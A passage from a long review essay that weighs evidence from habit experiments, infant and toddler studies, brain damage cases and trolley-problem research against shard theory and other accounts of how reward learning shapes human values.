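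In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which extra training failed to produce habits. Two were independent attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment, two used a task in which people avoided something unpleasant, and the fifth tested whether people would mistakenly make responses that no longer earned anything worth having. Longer training did not make people less flexible in any of them. Eva Pool and colleagues tried again in 2022 with four laboratories and a preregistered plan, and also found no overall effect of the amount of training. An exploratory analysis suggested that training made a difference in less anxious people, while more anxious people responded habitually from the start, but this needs testing in a new sample.

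Robert Hardwick and colleagues had more success in 2019 by limiting the time people had to respond. Volunteers practised for four days which key to press for each symbol, and then learned a new arrangement. They could use it accurately when they had time, but often pressed the old key when they had to respond within about 0.3 to 0.6 seconds. So practice does create habits in people, but people usually have time to override those habits.

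A few days of pressing buttons is also very little practice compared with 20 years of locking the same front door, so the failures don't show that people lack strong habits. But they make it risky to assume from experiments on rats that repeatedly acting on a motive makes it insensitive to its consequences.

### What counts as a heuristic

These results show that the word "heuristic" is ambiguous. Suppose a man buys coffee from the same kiosk every morning and then hears that it has switched to a bean he hates. If his heuristic is a cached response to the sight of the kiosk, he will probably buy the coffee anyway, at least the first time. If it is a tendency to favour plans that lead to good coffee, he will walk past. Knowing only that he has a coffee heuristic is therefore not enough to predict which he will do.

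Shard theorists can reply that mature shards work in the second way, because they use the world model to bid for plans, and that bodily states such as hunger help determine which shards are active. This explains why wants vary from hour to hour, and why people can drop a familiar plan as soon as they hear it won't work. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes an experiment in which volunteers poured and drank more of a fruit drink after seeing happy faces too briefly to notice them, but only if they were already thirsty. A shard that needs thirst to become active would fit this result, but so would Zhang and colleagues' equation.

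The reply does not explain when shards become flexible and when they become rigid. In Pope and Turner's story, the baby starts with a reflex and gradually learns to plan. Adams's rats started out sensitive to the consequences of pressing the lever and became insensitive with practice. Both changes may happen, but the theory needs a rule, such as the one Daw and colleagues propose, to predict which will happen in a given case.

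Salt is harder for shard theory to explain. The rats had never been rewarded by very salty water, so they had no reason to form a shard in favour of it. Any shard concerned with the lever would have opposed approaching it, and consulting the world model would only have confirmed that salt was coming. A shard theorist might say that, in a salt-depleted rat, the learned prediction of salt triggers a real reward as soon as the lever appears. But this reward could strengthen an approach only after the rat had made one, and the rats approached the first time they saw the lever in that state. An innate circuit must have been able to create the want immediately, with learning supplying only the knowledge of what the lever predicted.

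Turner's premises allow such a circuit, since they don't apply to the senses. But the circuit limits the causal claim, because two rats with identical reward histories can want opposite things if one of them is short of sodium.

A craving that disappears when the body recovers is not a value in the ordinary sense, and most of what people care about does not arise from any obvious deficit like a sodium shortage. Loneliness may be the closest parallel, since the neurons that Dulac's laboratory studies help make isolation unpleasant. To test this, researchers could raise mice that are never alone, teach them that a sound comes before unpleasant crowding, and then isolate them for the first time. If the mice approached the sound at once, an innate social need would have created a want that their past rewards could not explain.

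## How social values form in childhood

Robinson and Berridge's rats were drawn to salt they had never needed before because they had an innate circuit for it. In people, researchers look for such circuits mainly in newborns, who have had little time to learn.

### Rewards at birth

In the 1970s, Jacob Steiner put drops of flavoured liquid on the tongues of babies who were a few hours old and had not yet been fed. The babies relaxed and licked their lips at sweet liquids and gaped at bitter ones. Babies born without most of their cortex reacted the same way, so the reaction seems to come from the brainstem, which is part of Byrnes's steering subsystem.

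Babies can learn from these rewards within two days of birth. In 1984, Elliott Blass and colleagues repeatedly stroked the foreheads of babies aged 2 to 48 hours and then gave them sugar water. The babies began to suck and turn their heads when stroked, and most cried when the sugar water stopped. A missing reward should produce a negative prediction error, and the crying is consistent with that, though it doesn't show which brain circuits were responsible.

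Newborns have already learned some of their preferences. Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer reported in 1980 that babies under three days old could choose between recordings of two women by changing the length of the pauses in their sucking. Eight out of ten changed their sucking in the way that produced their own mother's voice. Genes can't specify one particular woman's voice, so the babies had presumably learned it in the womb, where hearing it was never followed by milk. Familiarity may be rewarding in itself, which would make it an innate reward, like sugar and warmth.

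### The wire mother and the cloth mother

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Harlow's Classic Studies Revealed the Importance of Maternal Contact*, most American psychologists in the 1950s thought that babies love their mothers because mothers feed them. In learning theory, this would make the mother a learned reinforcer, like the jingle of an ice-cream van. The baby sees her face before getting milk thousands of times, and eventually wants her for her own sake.

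In *The Nature of Love*, Harlow (1958) tested whether love comes from feeding, using newborn rhesus monkeys separated from their mothers. Eight of them lived with two artificial mothers, one made of bare wire and the other covered in soft cloth. Four got milk from the wire mother and four from the cloth one. If love came from feeding, each group should have preferred the mother that fed it. Instead, both groups spent far more time clinging to the cloth mother, and they ran to it for reassurance when something frightened them, such as a mechanical toy.

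The monkeys fed by the wire mother became less responsive to her as they grew older, which is even harder for the feeding theory to explain. If the theory were right, each feed would have made her a little more attractive, just as each piece of chocolate raised the prediction from the chime. The milk was not the problem, because in separate groups, monkeys with only a wire mother drank as much and gained as much weight as those with only a cloth mother. Harlow had expected contact to matter, but not to overshadow nursing so completely.

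The experiment refutes the claim that food is the reward behind love, but another reward could still be behind it. Soft contact may be an innate reward, and the cloth mother a learned reinforcer associated with it. The monkeys' attachment to a padded cylinder fits shard theory well, because a reward circuit that responds to softness is very crude. The British psychiatrist John Bowlby instead argued that natural selection had given infants a system for staying close to a caregiver, because infants that strayed were easy prey. This attachment theory largely replaced the food-based theory. It is compatible with the reward explanation if touch is one of the rewards through which Bowlby's system works.

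Two later findings suggest that a reward for softness isn't enough for normal social development. *Love in Infant Monkeys* (Harlow, 1959) describes monkeys that had no mother of either kind until they were about eight months old. They got much less reassurance from a cloth mother than the other monkeys did, and Harlow thought they had become incapable of lasting affection. The usual equations for learning from reward include no such age limit. The second finding is that many females raised with only a cloth mother later neglected or attacked their first babies, so contact comfort had not given them everything a normal upbringing provides.

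Harlow was probably too pessimistic about the damage from isolation, though. In the early 1970s, he and Stephen Suomi put monkeys that had spent their first six months alone with younger monkeys, which clung to them and tried to play. Over the following months, the isolated monkeys recovered most of their normal social behaviour. A companion that responds seems to provide something that a cloth surrogate does not. This fits Byrnes's longer list of social drives better than one limited to touch. But isolation is so severe that it may have damaged many things besides the monkeys' capacity for affection.

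### Do infants prefer helpers?

If values are heuristics learned from reward, a newborn has rewards but hardly any values. *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007) seemed to show that babies start caring about how others behave long before anyone could have taught them to. Babies watched a wooden shape with googly eyes try and fail to climb a hill. One character (the helper) pushed it up from below, and another (the hinderer) pushed it back down. When offered both characters, 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 of the six-month-olds reached for the helper. Other babies preferred the helper to a neutral character, and the neutral character to the hinderer.

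*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012), by Damian Scarf and colleagues, offers a simpler explanation for babies' preference for the helper. The climber bounced happily when it reached the top, so babies may have liked whichever character appeared with the bouncing. When Scarf's group made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, after the hinderer had pushed it down, babies preferred the hinderer. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that the climber's eyes must point up the hill, or babies can't tell that it wants to get there. In her experiments, babies preferred the helper when the climber looked towards its goal, whether or not it bounced.

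Other laboratories had trouble repeating the original result. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) reports two failed attempts using a version in which a puppet struggles to open a box. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020), 16 of 32 infants chose the helper, even though the researchers had detailed advice from Hamlin.

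The largest test came in 2024 from ManyBabies, an international group of laboratories that run the same experiment. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca, Yuen and colleagues tested 1,018 babies in 37 laboratories and could use the results of 567, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. Among babies who saw one character help another up a hill and a third push it down, 49.3% chose the helper. In a control condition, the characters pushed a lifeless object up or down the hill, and 55.9% of babies chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%.

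Hamlin was the senior author, so the result is hard to blame on hostile or careless researchers. Reinecke (2025), in *Are babies moral blank slates?*, points out that babies in the replication watched a video, whereas those in the original study watched a live puppet show. Michael Frank, who founded ManyBabies, also warned against immediately concluding that the original finding was wrong.

*Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, a meta-analysis that followed the failed replication, combines 181 results from 4,036 infants up to 32 months old and puts the overall preference for kind or fair characters at 64%. Even this figure suggests that the original experiment overestimated the preference. If each baby had a 64% chance of choosing the helper, all 12 six-month-olds would do so in only about one in 200 experiments. The true preference may well be below 64%. The ManyBabies study was easily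 large enough to detect a preference of that size but did not. The meta-analysis found no sign of publication bias, but larger studies reported smaller effects, which often happens when small studies that find nothing go unpublished.

Live shows and films also gave different results, which lends some support to Reinecke's point. But Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, used recorded puppet shows over Zoom and still found that infants looked longer at a puppet that returned a lost ball than at one that took it away. Infants showed no preference for the more helpful puppet when each puppet acted out of character once at the start and then in character four times. Parents and siblings are rarely that consistent, so even a real preference might not guide a baby much at home.

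### Five days old

The most surprising evidence comes from *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (Geraci, Surian and colleagues, 2025). Newborns in a hospital in Sicily watched two looping cartoons side by side, with plain grey balls as characters. In the first experiment, one ball approached another or backed away from it. In the second, one ball pushed a struggling ball up or down a slope. The third repeated the second with new babies. In the control versions, the other ball was a lifeless object. The table shows the newborns' average looking times.

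| Experiment | Friendly side | Unfriendly side | Newborns who looked longer at the friendly side | Same figure in the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach or avoid | 44.5 seconds | 25.1 seconds | 14 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Help or hinder | 45.6 seconds | 30.1 seconds | 14 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| Help or hinder, repeated | 45.2 seconds | 28.2 seconds | 14 of 18 | no control group |

A five-day-old baby has never seen anyone help a ball up a hill, so learning is unlikely to explain the result. If it holds up, genes specify much more than the crude face detector in Byrnes's account, including something about how two other creatures interact.

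In the second experiment, the preference appeared only in the first of the two minutes. During that minute, newborns in the control group looked longer at the object going down the slope, so they weren't indifferent to simple movement. The repeat experiment had no control group because one of the researchers changed universities and lost access to newborns. Geraci and colleagues accept that the babies may have responded to how well the balls' movements matched, without any sense that helping is good.

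Infants may look longer at something without valuing it. It is also odd that 78% of newborns would favour helping if only 49% of babies several months older did, though looking and reaching may measure different things. Infants' reactions to helpers are currently weak evidence against shard theory. Finding no such reactions would also be only weak evidence for the theory, because evolved motives can appear late, as puberty shows. *A sociomoral quarrel*, a critique of the idea of an innate moral core, dates the first clear moral behaviour to between 18 and 24 months, when children begin to recognise themselves as separate from others and can feel sorry for them.

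### Why toddlers help

By eighteen months, most children will hand a stranger a dropped pen. In 2006, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported that 22 of 24 children that age helped an unfamiliar adult at least once in a series of small mishaps. The toddlers picked things up when the adult tried and failed to reach them, but did so much less often when the adult had thrown them down on purpose, so they weren't just playing a game of handing things over.

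*Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016) reports that toddlers help whether or not anyone encourages or thanks them, and that two-year-olds will solve a problem for an adult who hasn't noticed it. *The roots of human altruism* (2008) reports that chimpanzees also help in simple ways without getting anything in return, and concludes that human infants are naturally altruistic.

In 2012, Robert Hepach and colleagues studied why young children help by measuring their pupils, which widen when a person is tense or alert. Two-year-olds' pupils were wider after they had watched an adult struggle without getting any help than after they had helped the adult themselves. Seeing someone else help relaxed them just as much as helping. If they had wanted only thanks, they should have been less satisfied when someone else got the credit. The children seemed to care about the adult's problem, as Byrnes's Sympathy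 Reward would predict, although pupil size shows arousal rather than pleasure or concern.

Fearful faces may be an early source of concern for others. Grossmann, Missana and Krol (2018), in *The neurodevelopmental precursors of altruistic behavior in infancy*, tracked the eyes of seven-month-olds and tested how helpful they were at fourteen months. Babies who first looked longer at fearful faces and then turned away more readily tended to be more helpful. Their responses to happy and angry faces did not predict helpfulness. This is a correlation, and something else about the babies or their families could explain both how they looked at fearful faces and their later helpfulness.

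Warneken and Tomasello argue that a 14-month-old has had very few chances to get a reward for helping. Audun Dahl's observations in American homes cast doubt on this, since families often encouraged babies to help and thanked them when they did. In 2017, Dahl and colleagues tested the effect of encouragement on 69 infants aged 13 to 18 months. Half heard encouragement and praise during simple helping tasks. Among those under 15 months, the encouraged infants helped about twice as often as the others, and they kept helping more in several later tasks after the encouragement stopped. Encouragement made no difference among the older infants.

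These results are consistent with each other if adults' reactions matter most when children are just beginning to help. Experiments on two-year-olds would then miss the period when social reward has the most influence. However, encouragement may only have shown the youngest infants what to do. *From action to ethics* (2023) argues for a middle position in which care develops gradually from babies' earliest interactions with the people around them, so it is a mistake to look for a fully formed altruistic motive at the start.

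### When a prize weakens a motive

In *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) found that rewarding toddlers for helping made them less helpful, the opposite of what we would expect if reward strengthens whatever leads to it. An adult at a desk dropped things and reached for them. Each time they helped, some toddlers received a cube they could drop into a machine that jingled. The adult thanked and praised others, and took the object from the rest without a word. Once a child had helped five times, the adult stopped reacting to the help and the researchers put an attractive musical toy at the other end of the room, so the child had to leave the toy to help.

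The toddlers who had received nothing helped on 89% of these later trials, those who had received praise on 81%, and those who had received cubes on 53%. Each group had only 12 children. Two in the cube group stopped helping altogether, but even without them the group's average would have been about 64%. *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing* (2016) reports a similar effect for sharing.

The learning rule in the chocolate example can't explain this. Suppose that helping is worth 0.5 to a toddler in itself, that a cube adds 1, and that the learning rate is again 0.5. After five cubes, the reward the toddler expects from helping rises from 0.5 to 1.47. When the cubes stop, it falls to 0.98, then 0.74, then 0.62, and gradually returns to 0.5. It never drops below what a toddler who got no cubes expects, so the rewarded toddlers should have helped at least as much as the others.

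Psychologists usually explain the drop by a change in how people see the activity. In the best-known experiment, which Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published in 1973, nursery-school children who liked drawing were promised a certificate for it. A week or two later, they spent 8.6% of their free time drawing, compared with 16.7% for children who got no certificate and 18.1% for children who got one as a surprise. A surprise produces the larger prediction error, but only the promised certificate reduced drawing, seemingly because the children came to see drawing as a way of getting certificates.

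A 20-month-old surely can't reason, as an older child might, "I must be doing this for the prize". Warneken and Tomasello suggest that toddlers instead come to treat helping as a means to something better. Toddlers may also be disappointed when the cube doesn't arrive and experience this as a penalty, which the simple learning rule has no term for.

Researchers have long disagreed about how common this effect is. In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined 96 experiments and found that rewards did no harm on average, except when people expected a prize merely for taking part. In 1999, Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments and found that prizes for completing an interesting task reduced the time people later chose to spend on it by 0.36 standard deviations, while praise increased it by 0.33. Prizes had a more harmful effect on children than on college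 students, and praise helped children less. Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko replied in 2001 that prizes make people more willing to do dull tasks, and do harm mainly when they are only loosely tied to performance. The toddlers already liked helping and got a cube however well they did it, so even Cameron and her colleagues would expect some harm.

None of this refutes the claim that reward builds values, because a prize is different from a reward signal in the brain. Kou Murayama and colleagues showed the difference in 2010 by scanning the brains of 28 people as they played an enjoyable game in which they tried to stop a stopwatch at exactly five seconds. Half of them earned money for each success. In a second session, when nobody could earn anything, success still activated the striatum in people who had never been paid. In those who had, the response largely disappeared, and they were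 also less likely to play during a break. The money had apparently weakened the reward signal that the game itself produced.

A toddler who helps for nothing may therefore still be getting plenty of reward, if seeing the adult reach her pen is rewarding. Warneken and Tomasello similarly describe intrinsic motivation as the helpful act being rewarding in itself. Their experiment is strong evidence against the idea that toddlers learn to help for treats, but not against Byrnes's view. It also somewhat supports the view that goals determine what is rewarding, because the cube seems to have changed what the children were trying to achieve.

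### Brain damage in infancy and adulthood

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the front of the brain, helps people connect a situation with how its outcome is likely to feel. If people build their social values by learning such connections, damage to this region should do more harm to a baby than to an adult who has already learned these connections.

In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two people with early damage to the prefrontal cortex. A car had run over one of them at 15 months, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other at 3 months. At 20 and 23 they had normal intelligence, but they lied, stole, neglected their own children and showed little remorse. They had grown up in stable homes with well-behaved siblings. When they discussed moral dilemmas, they mostly talked about avoiding punishment. Adults with later damage to the same region also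 make decisions that damage their lives, but they can usually still explain social rules and the reasons for them.

In 2014, Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues compared larger groups, though fewer than ten of their patients had suffered the damage while growing up. Those patients were more willing than other people to approve of breaking a moral rule or hurting somebody for their own benefit. Patients who suffered the damage as adults rejected such selfish acts as firmly as healthy people did, even though other research has found them unusually willing to accept harming one person to save several.

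This pattern is unusual because children often recover from brain injuries better than adults do. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* cites evidence that earlier damage does less harm to general thinking but more to social and moral reasoning. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* suggests that this happens because other parts of the brain may need signals from this region to develop normally, and because adults can draw on what they learned while the region still worked.

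If the second reason is correct, it supports every theory in which values depend on learning, including shard theory and Byrnes's. The patients presumably had intact innate reward circuits and parents who tried to teach them. It is less clear what they failed to learn. They may have been unable to connect a brother's tears with their own discomfort, or unable to learn from any kind of punishment. If the first reason is correct, their damage was effectively much larger than it looked on a scan, and comparing them with adults is unfair.

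With so few patients, other differences matter too. The patients with early damage had lived with it for most of their lives, including all their years at school. Doctors are also more likely to write about a child with a brain injury who later steals than about one who develops normally. The case report *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* adds that the effects may appear only later in life, when social demands increase, so a child who seems well at six may not be a counterexample.

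The adults with later damage gave the right answers about selfish acts, but many of them still behave badly. They may have retained their knowledge of the rules better than the lasting influence on choice that makes something a value.

### How learning from reward changes with age

A child and an adult with healthy brains may learn different things from the same reward. In 2019, Kate Nussenbaum and Catherine Hartley reviewed ten years of research on this. The clearest trend was that choices become less random with age, as people use what they have learned more consistently. Findings were inconsistent on how age affects the learning rate, which is how much each new outcome changes a person's expectations.

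Findings conflict on how adolescents learn from bad outcomes. In 2016, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues found that adolescents learned from rewards as well as adults did, but less well from punishments. In 2022, Gail Rosenbaum and colleagues tested people aged 8 to 27 and found that adolescents gave more weight than children or adults to outcomes that were worse than expected. Differences between the tasks may fully explain the conflict. Maria Eckstein and colleagues gave three learning tasks to the same 291 people, aged 8 to 30, and found that a person's learning rate in one task was a poor predictor of their learning rate in another.

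If such differences do occur outside the laboratory, they could matter a good deal. Suppose a group of classmates is friendly to a girl half the time, which counts as 1, and ignores her the other half, which counts as 0. If she learns equally fast from good and bad surprises, her prediction settles around 0.5. If her learning rate is 0.4 for bad surprises and 0.2 for good ones, it settles where the two balance:

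0.5 × 0.2 × (1 − prediction) = 0.5 × 0.4 × prediction

The solution is one third, or two thirds if the two rates are reversed. Treatment that would have made her keen on the group at 9 or 25 might make her give up on it at 15, so a record of her rewards would need to include her age at each one.

Children also seem to use a world model more as they grow up. In a 2016 experiment by Johannes Decker and colleagues, children aged 8 to 12 relied on cached choice, while adolescents and especially adults also worked out consequences. Claire Smid and colleagues later used a simpler task and found signs of model-based choice in children as young as five, so the younger children in Decker's experiment may just have found the task confusing. Even toddlers can see what an adult is reaching for and fetch it, so older children can probably plan to some extent.

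Bianca Westhoff and colleagues came closest to studying social values directly. In 2021, they scanned 74 people aged 9 to 21 who were learning by trial and error which of two options earned money, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for a stranger. All ages could learn for both, but learning for the stranger kept improving to a later age. The lower striatum responded to prediction errors about a person's own money at every age. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, whose early loss seems to leave people selfish, responded to errors about the stranger's money, and did so more strongly in older participants. Because the experiment compared people of different ages rather than following them as they grew up, it can't show whether caring about strangers strengthened this response or the response made people care.

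## Moral rules as learned heuristics

People who care about strangers may still refuse to kill one to save five others. This is hard to explain with any theory in which values come from reward. If reward has taught people to want others to live, it isn't obvious why they would keep a rule against killing when breaking it would save more lives.

*Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) and *Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) propose an explanation based on the difference between cached and model-based choice. On this account, people use a world model to work out an act's consequences, but they also have a cached aversion to acts such as hitting and pushing, because these have usually led to a scolding or somebody's tears. The aversion is attached to the act, so it remains even when the act would do good.

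### The switch and the footbridge

Both apply the idea to the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. Most people think it is acceptable to flip a switch that diverts the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one man. Few think it is acceptable to push a large man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley. If the switch instead opens a trapdoor under the man on the footbridge, approval falls in between.

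The psychologist Joshua Greene proposed an influential earlier theory that emotion opposes pushing one person to save five and reasoning favours it. Cushman objects that both responses need both emotion and reasoning. Someone who wants to save the five has to care about them, and someone who recoils from pushing has to recognise what kind of act it is. In Cushman's account, pushing feels worse than flipping a switch because people have learned since childhood that pushing others usually has bad results. This learning depends on context, so swinging a hammer at a shin feels bad but swinging it at a nail doesn't.

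This doesn't explain why the trapdoor seems worse than the side track, since both involve a switch. The trolley has to hit the man on the footbridge for the five to survive, whereas the death of the man on the side track is only a side effect of saving them. Cushman suggests that adopting the goal of harming someone is a mental act that has itself led to bad outcomes in the past. Crockett suggests that people flinch from the thought of a death and give less weight to whatever follows from it. Switching to the side track saves the five whether or not anyone thinks about the man there, but the trapdoor saves them only through the man's death, so people who flinch from his death also give less weight to the rescue.

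Crockett adds up the influences for and against an act and converts the total into a probability. If doing nothing scores 0, the formula is:

probability of acting = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

Suppose that each life counts for 0.5, that flinching halves the weight of a death and of anything that depends on it, and that pushing someone has a cached value of −2.

| Case | Five lives saved | One death | Cached value of the act | Total | Probability of acting |
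|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side track | +2.5 | −0.25 | 0 | +2.25 | 90% |
| Trapdoor | +1.25 | −0.25 | 0 | +1 | 73% |
| Push | +1.25 | −0.25 | −2 | −1 | 27% |

These illustrative numbers put the three cases in the right order only because the aversion is set at a convenient −2. The account is easier to test if researchers measure the aversion separately. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) did this by asking people how upset they would feel about, for example, stabbing a fellow actor with a fake knife in a play, or seeing a footballer break a leg. Cushman reports that dislike of the harmless acts strongly predicted who would condemn sacrificing one person to save several, even when the two tasks were two years apart, while dislike of the injuries predicted it weakly or not at all.

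The table also implies that people would probably push the man if it saved more than nine others. Yet some people say they would never do it, and most think it is wrong to buy or sell organs even if a market would distribute them better. A cached value explains reluctance much better than it explains refusal however great the benefit. Cushman acknowledges this difficulty in *From moral concern to moral constraint*, which points out that morality often feels like an absolute constraint rather than one more thing to weigh.

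The idea that moral rules are learned heuristics offers a reason why people usually think it worse to poison someone than to withhold an antidote. Brain circuits that store cached values seem to attach them more readily to actions than to doing nothing. In a brain-scanning experiment that Cushman cites, people who condemned harmful omissions more strongly had more activity in regions involved in deliberate control, but there was no such link for harmful actions.

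### Firing a fake gun

If the aversion is attached to the act, people should feel it even when they know that nobody will be hurt. The same logic applies to the experiments in which researchers made a rat's food pellets unwanted and then checked whether it kept pressing the lever. For *Simulating Murder*, Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012) recruited 108 people and asked some of them to perform five pretend attacks. These participants hit a man's shin with a hammer (he wore a pipe under a fake trouser leg), smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a heavy replica gun in the man's face, drew a rubber knife across his throat, and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table.

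A second group watched an experimenter do the same things. A third group made similar movements with no pretend victim, such as hammering an imaginary nail or cutting a cardboard loaf. Everyone first spent a minute thinking about what they would do or see. The researchers measured participants' resistance to blood flow, which rises when blood vessels tighten under stress. The table shows the average change from rest.

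| Group | Before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Performed pretend attacks | +75 | +47 |
| Watched pretend attacks | +34 | +10 |
| Performed harmless acts | +29 | −28 |

Performers and watchers already differed in the first minute, before anyone had acted (90 against 31). Both groups could imagine an injury equally well, so imagining one is unlikely to explain the difference. But the difference was only just statistically significant, individuals varied widely, and the researchers had no usable readings for about a third of participants. The watchers also reported feeling just as bad as the performers.

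Performing differs from watching in other ways too. People may feel foolish attacking a stranger with a rubber knife, or worry that the gun might go off. The link with moral judgement is also unclear. Over the whole experiment, people with stronger stress responses were less willing to sacrifice one person to save several (a correlation of −0.32). This correlation was weaker among the performers (−0.36) than among the watchers (−0.49), the opposite of what we might expect if aversion to performing the act drives the judgement. But with about 25 people in each group, the difference could easily be chance.

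The experiment is reasonable evidence that people dislike performing harmful acts as well as causing harm, but it doesn't show where the dislike comes from. Either an innate reluctance to attack people or a rule learned from parents could produce the same results. Researchers could test stage actors who have performed hundreds of pretend stabbings. If the aversion is a cached prediction that stabbing ends badly, each performance should have weakened it, at least in the theatre.

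### Learning not to kill without killing

Hardly anyone has been punished for shooting a person, and the participants in the pretend attacks, who were mostly Harvard undergraduates, probably hadn't been either. Cushman suggests that some aversions instead generalise from milder acts. For example, small children often push each other, and they do it less as they experience the results.

Generalisation can't be the whole explanation. Parents scold children for snatching toys far more often than for anything like firing a gun, yet participants seemed to find firing the gun one of the worst acts. Their aversion must depend on knowing what guns do.

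Cushman replies that people can also acquire cached values by watching others or listening to them. For example, someone who sees another person get a shock after a signal will later sweat at the signal. Crockett adds that the brain may rehearse acts in imagination and store the results. These are plausible ways to learn not to kill, but they imply that the world model determines much of what the aversion is about. Reward and penalty still matter because something has to make the imagined result unpleasant.

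The psychologist James Blair proposed that people innately find others' crying and expressions of pain unpleasant, and so come to dislike the acts that usually cause them. People with psychopathy react unusually weakly to signs of distress, as his theory requires. But they are also bad at learning to avoid other acts with unpleasant results, so it is hard to tell which problem matters more. Byrnes's Sympathy Reward could produce the same aversion. Either way, an aversion learned through empathy could later arise without it, as when someone hesitates to hit a doll.

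People also learn many rules, such as not to eat pork, by being told them. They can apply these rules deliberately, so moral thinking doesn't divide neatly into automatic rules and reasoned concern for outcomes. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes experiments in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms. Such reflection increased their sensitivity to costs and benefits in only one of three experiments.

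Cushman suggests that a rule someone has been told may become automatic with use, or that reward may strengthen the mental act of applying it. The second possibility is very close to shard theory, which depends on reward strengthening thoughts as well as movements. Circuits that include the striatum appear to help select what people keep in mind, which is some evidence for this mechanism, but nobody has shown that reward strengthens a moral rule in this way.

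Some aversions probably aren't learned from reward. In a well-known psychology story, the siblings Julie and Mark have sex once, in secret, with no chance of pregnancy. Many people condemn them, suggest harms such as birth defects, and still condemn them after accepting that there was no harm. Cushman thinks these people are looking for bad consequences to justify an aversion to the act. But he accepts that the aversion to sibling incest comes at least partly from an evolved system for detecting kin. A feeling that something is "just wrong" is therefore not evidence that past punishment produced the feeling.

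Ayars (2016), in *Can Model-Free Learning Explain Deontological Moral Judgments?*, argues that Cushman's framework can explain why intentions matter only by making unsupported assumptions. The framework also has trouble explaining exceptions to rules. Most people would let someone go to the front of a queue to ask whether they are in the right building, but a cached aversion to queue-jumping gives no reason to treat this case differently. *Resource-rational contractualism* proposes that moral rules are shortcuts to what people would agree on if they had time to negotiate. This more easily explains how people handle new cases, although they would still need a reason to care about agreement.

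### Learning when to break a rule

People can also learn from experience how far to trust moral rules in general. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, tested this in four experiments with 2,328 people. Participants faced 13 realistic dilemmas, such as whether to buy stolen financial records to convict tax evaders. In each, one option followed a moral rule and the other broke it for an apparently greater good. After each choice, participants read what happened next. For some, breaking the rule always turned out well and following it always turned out badly, while for the others it was the reverse. The table shows the results of the first experiment.

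| Which choice turned out well | Broke the rule in the first dilemma | Broke the rule in the last dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the rule | 51.8% | 68.2% |
| Following the rule | 55.7% | 44.3% |

What participants learned also affected how they donated real money. In the second experiment, they divided £200 between two medical charities, one of which supports deliberately infecting healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine development. Those who had seen rule-breaking succeed gave this charity £97.70 on average, compared with £86.73 from the others. In the third experiment, the difference in donations across all participants was not statistically significant. The effect was clearer in people whose choices suggested that they had learned about rules in general, rather than about whether to act or do nothing. In the fourth experiment, participants like these still showed the effect about two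 hours later, in what they thought was an unrelated study.

In the second experiment, Maier and colleagues also asked people to imagine harmless versions of harmful acts, such as firing a prop gun. The two groups disliked these acts about equally (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations). Their choices had changed, but their aversion had not detectably. Cushman and Crockett would expect this if cached aversions change slowly, but an innate aversion would also have stayed the same.

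More than 5% of people may stick to moral rules whatever the consequences. The researchers infer that 5% is the maximum because the choices of about 95% showed some kind of learning, but that inference is too strong. When breaking rules always turned out well, 32% of participants in the first experiment still followed the rule in the last dilemma. Also, some of those whose choices showed learning may have learned only whether acting tends to work out better than doing nothing.

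In the researchers' theory, the reward people learn from is their own judgement of how good or bad a decision was. Someone who didn't care about the people in the stories would have had little to learn from. The experiments therefore show how people can use the values they already have to learn when to follow rules, but not where those values came from.

*Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* (Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this kind of learning is cached or model-based. In the task, 130 people each made 125 decisions about a runaway wagon full of germs. They could send it towards a reservoir, where it might infect about 100 people with a disease that kills 2% of them, or break a safety rule and send it down a closed track, where it might kill a colleague. A computer error sent the wagon the other way 30% of the time.

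These errors distinguish the two kinds of learning. Suppose someone chooses the closed track, an error sends the wagon to the reservoir, and nobody is hurt. A person who relies on cached results will tend to choose the closed track again because that choice ended well, while a person who uses a world model will see that the reservoir was safe and become more likely to choose the reservoir.

When the computer worked properly, people repeated their choice 90.2% of the time after a good outcome and 87.0% after a bad one. After an error, the figures were 88.6% and 88.7%. Purely cached learning would have produced a similar gap in both situations, and purely model-based learning would have reversed the gap after errors. The results suggest a mixture of the two, and model-based learning had an average weight of 45% in the researchers' model. Moral choices can apparently leave cached traces, but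 the effects were small, and participants may have learned about the two tracks rather than about the value of following rules.

### Do habits of cooperation carry over?

*A computational theory of learning moral weights* applies the same idea to the question of whose welfare people consider. It proposes that people come to give someone's welfare more weight if considering it has turned out better than expected. Its evidence comes from simulated agents, some in markets that reward cooperation with strangers and others in environments that reward exploitation.

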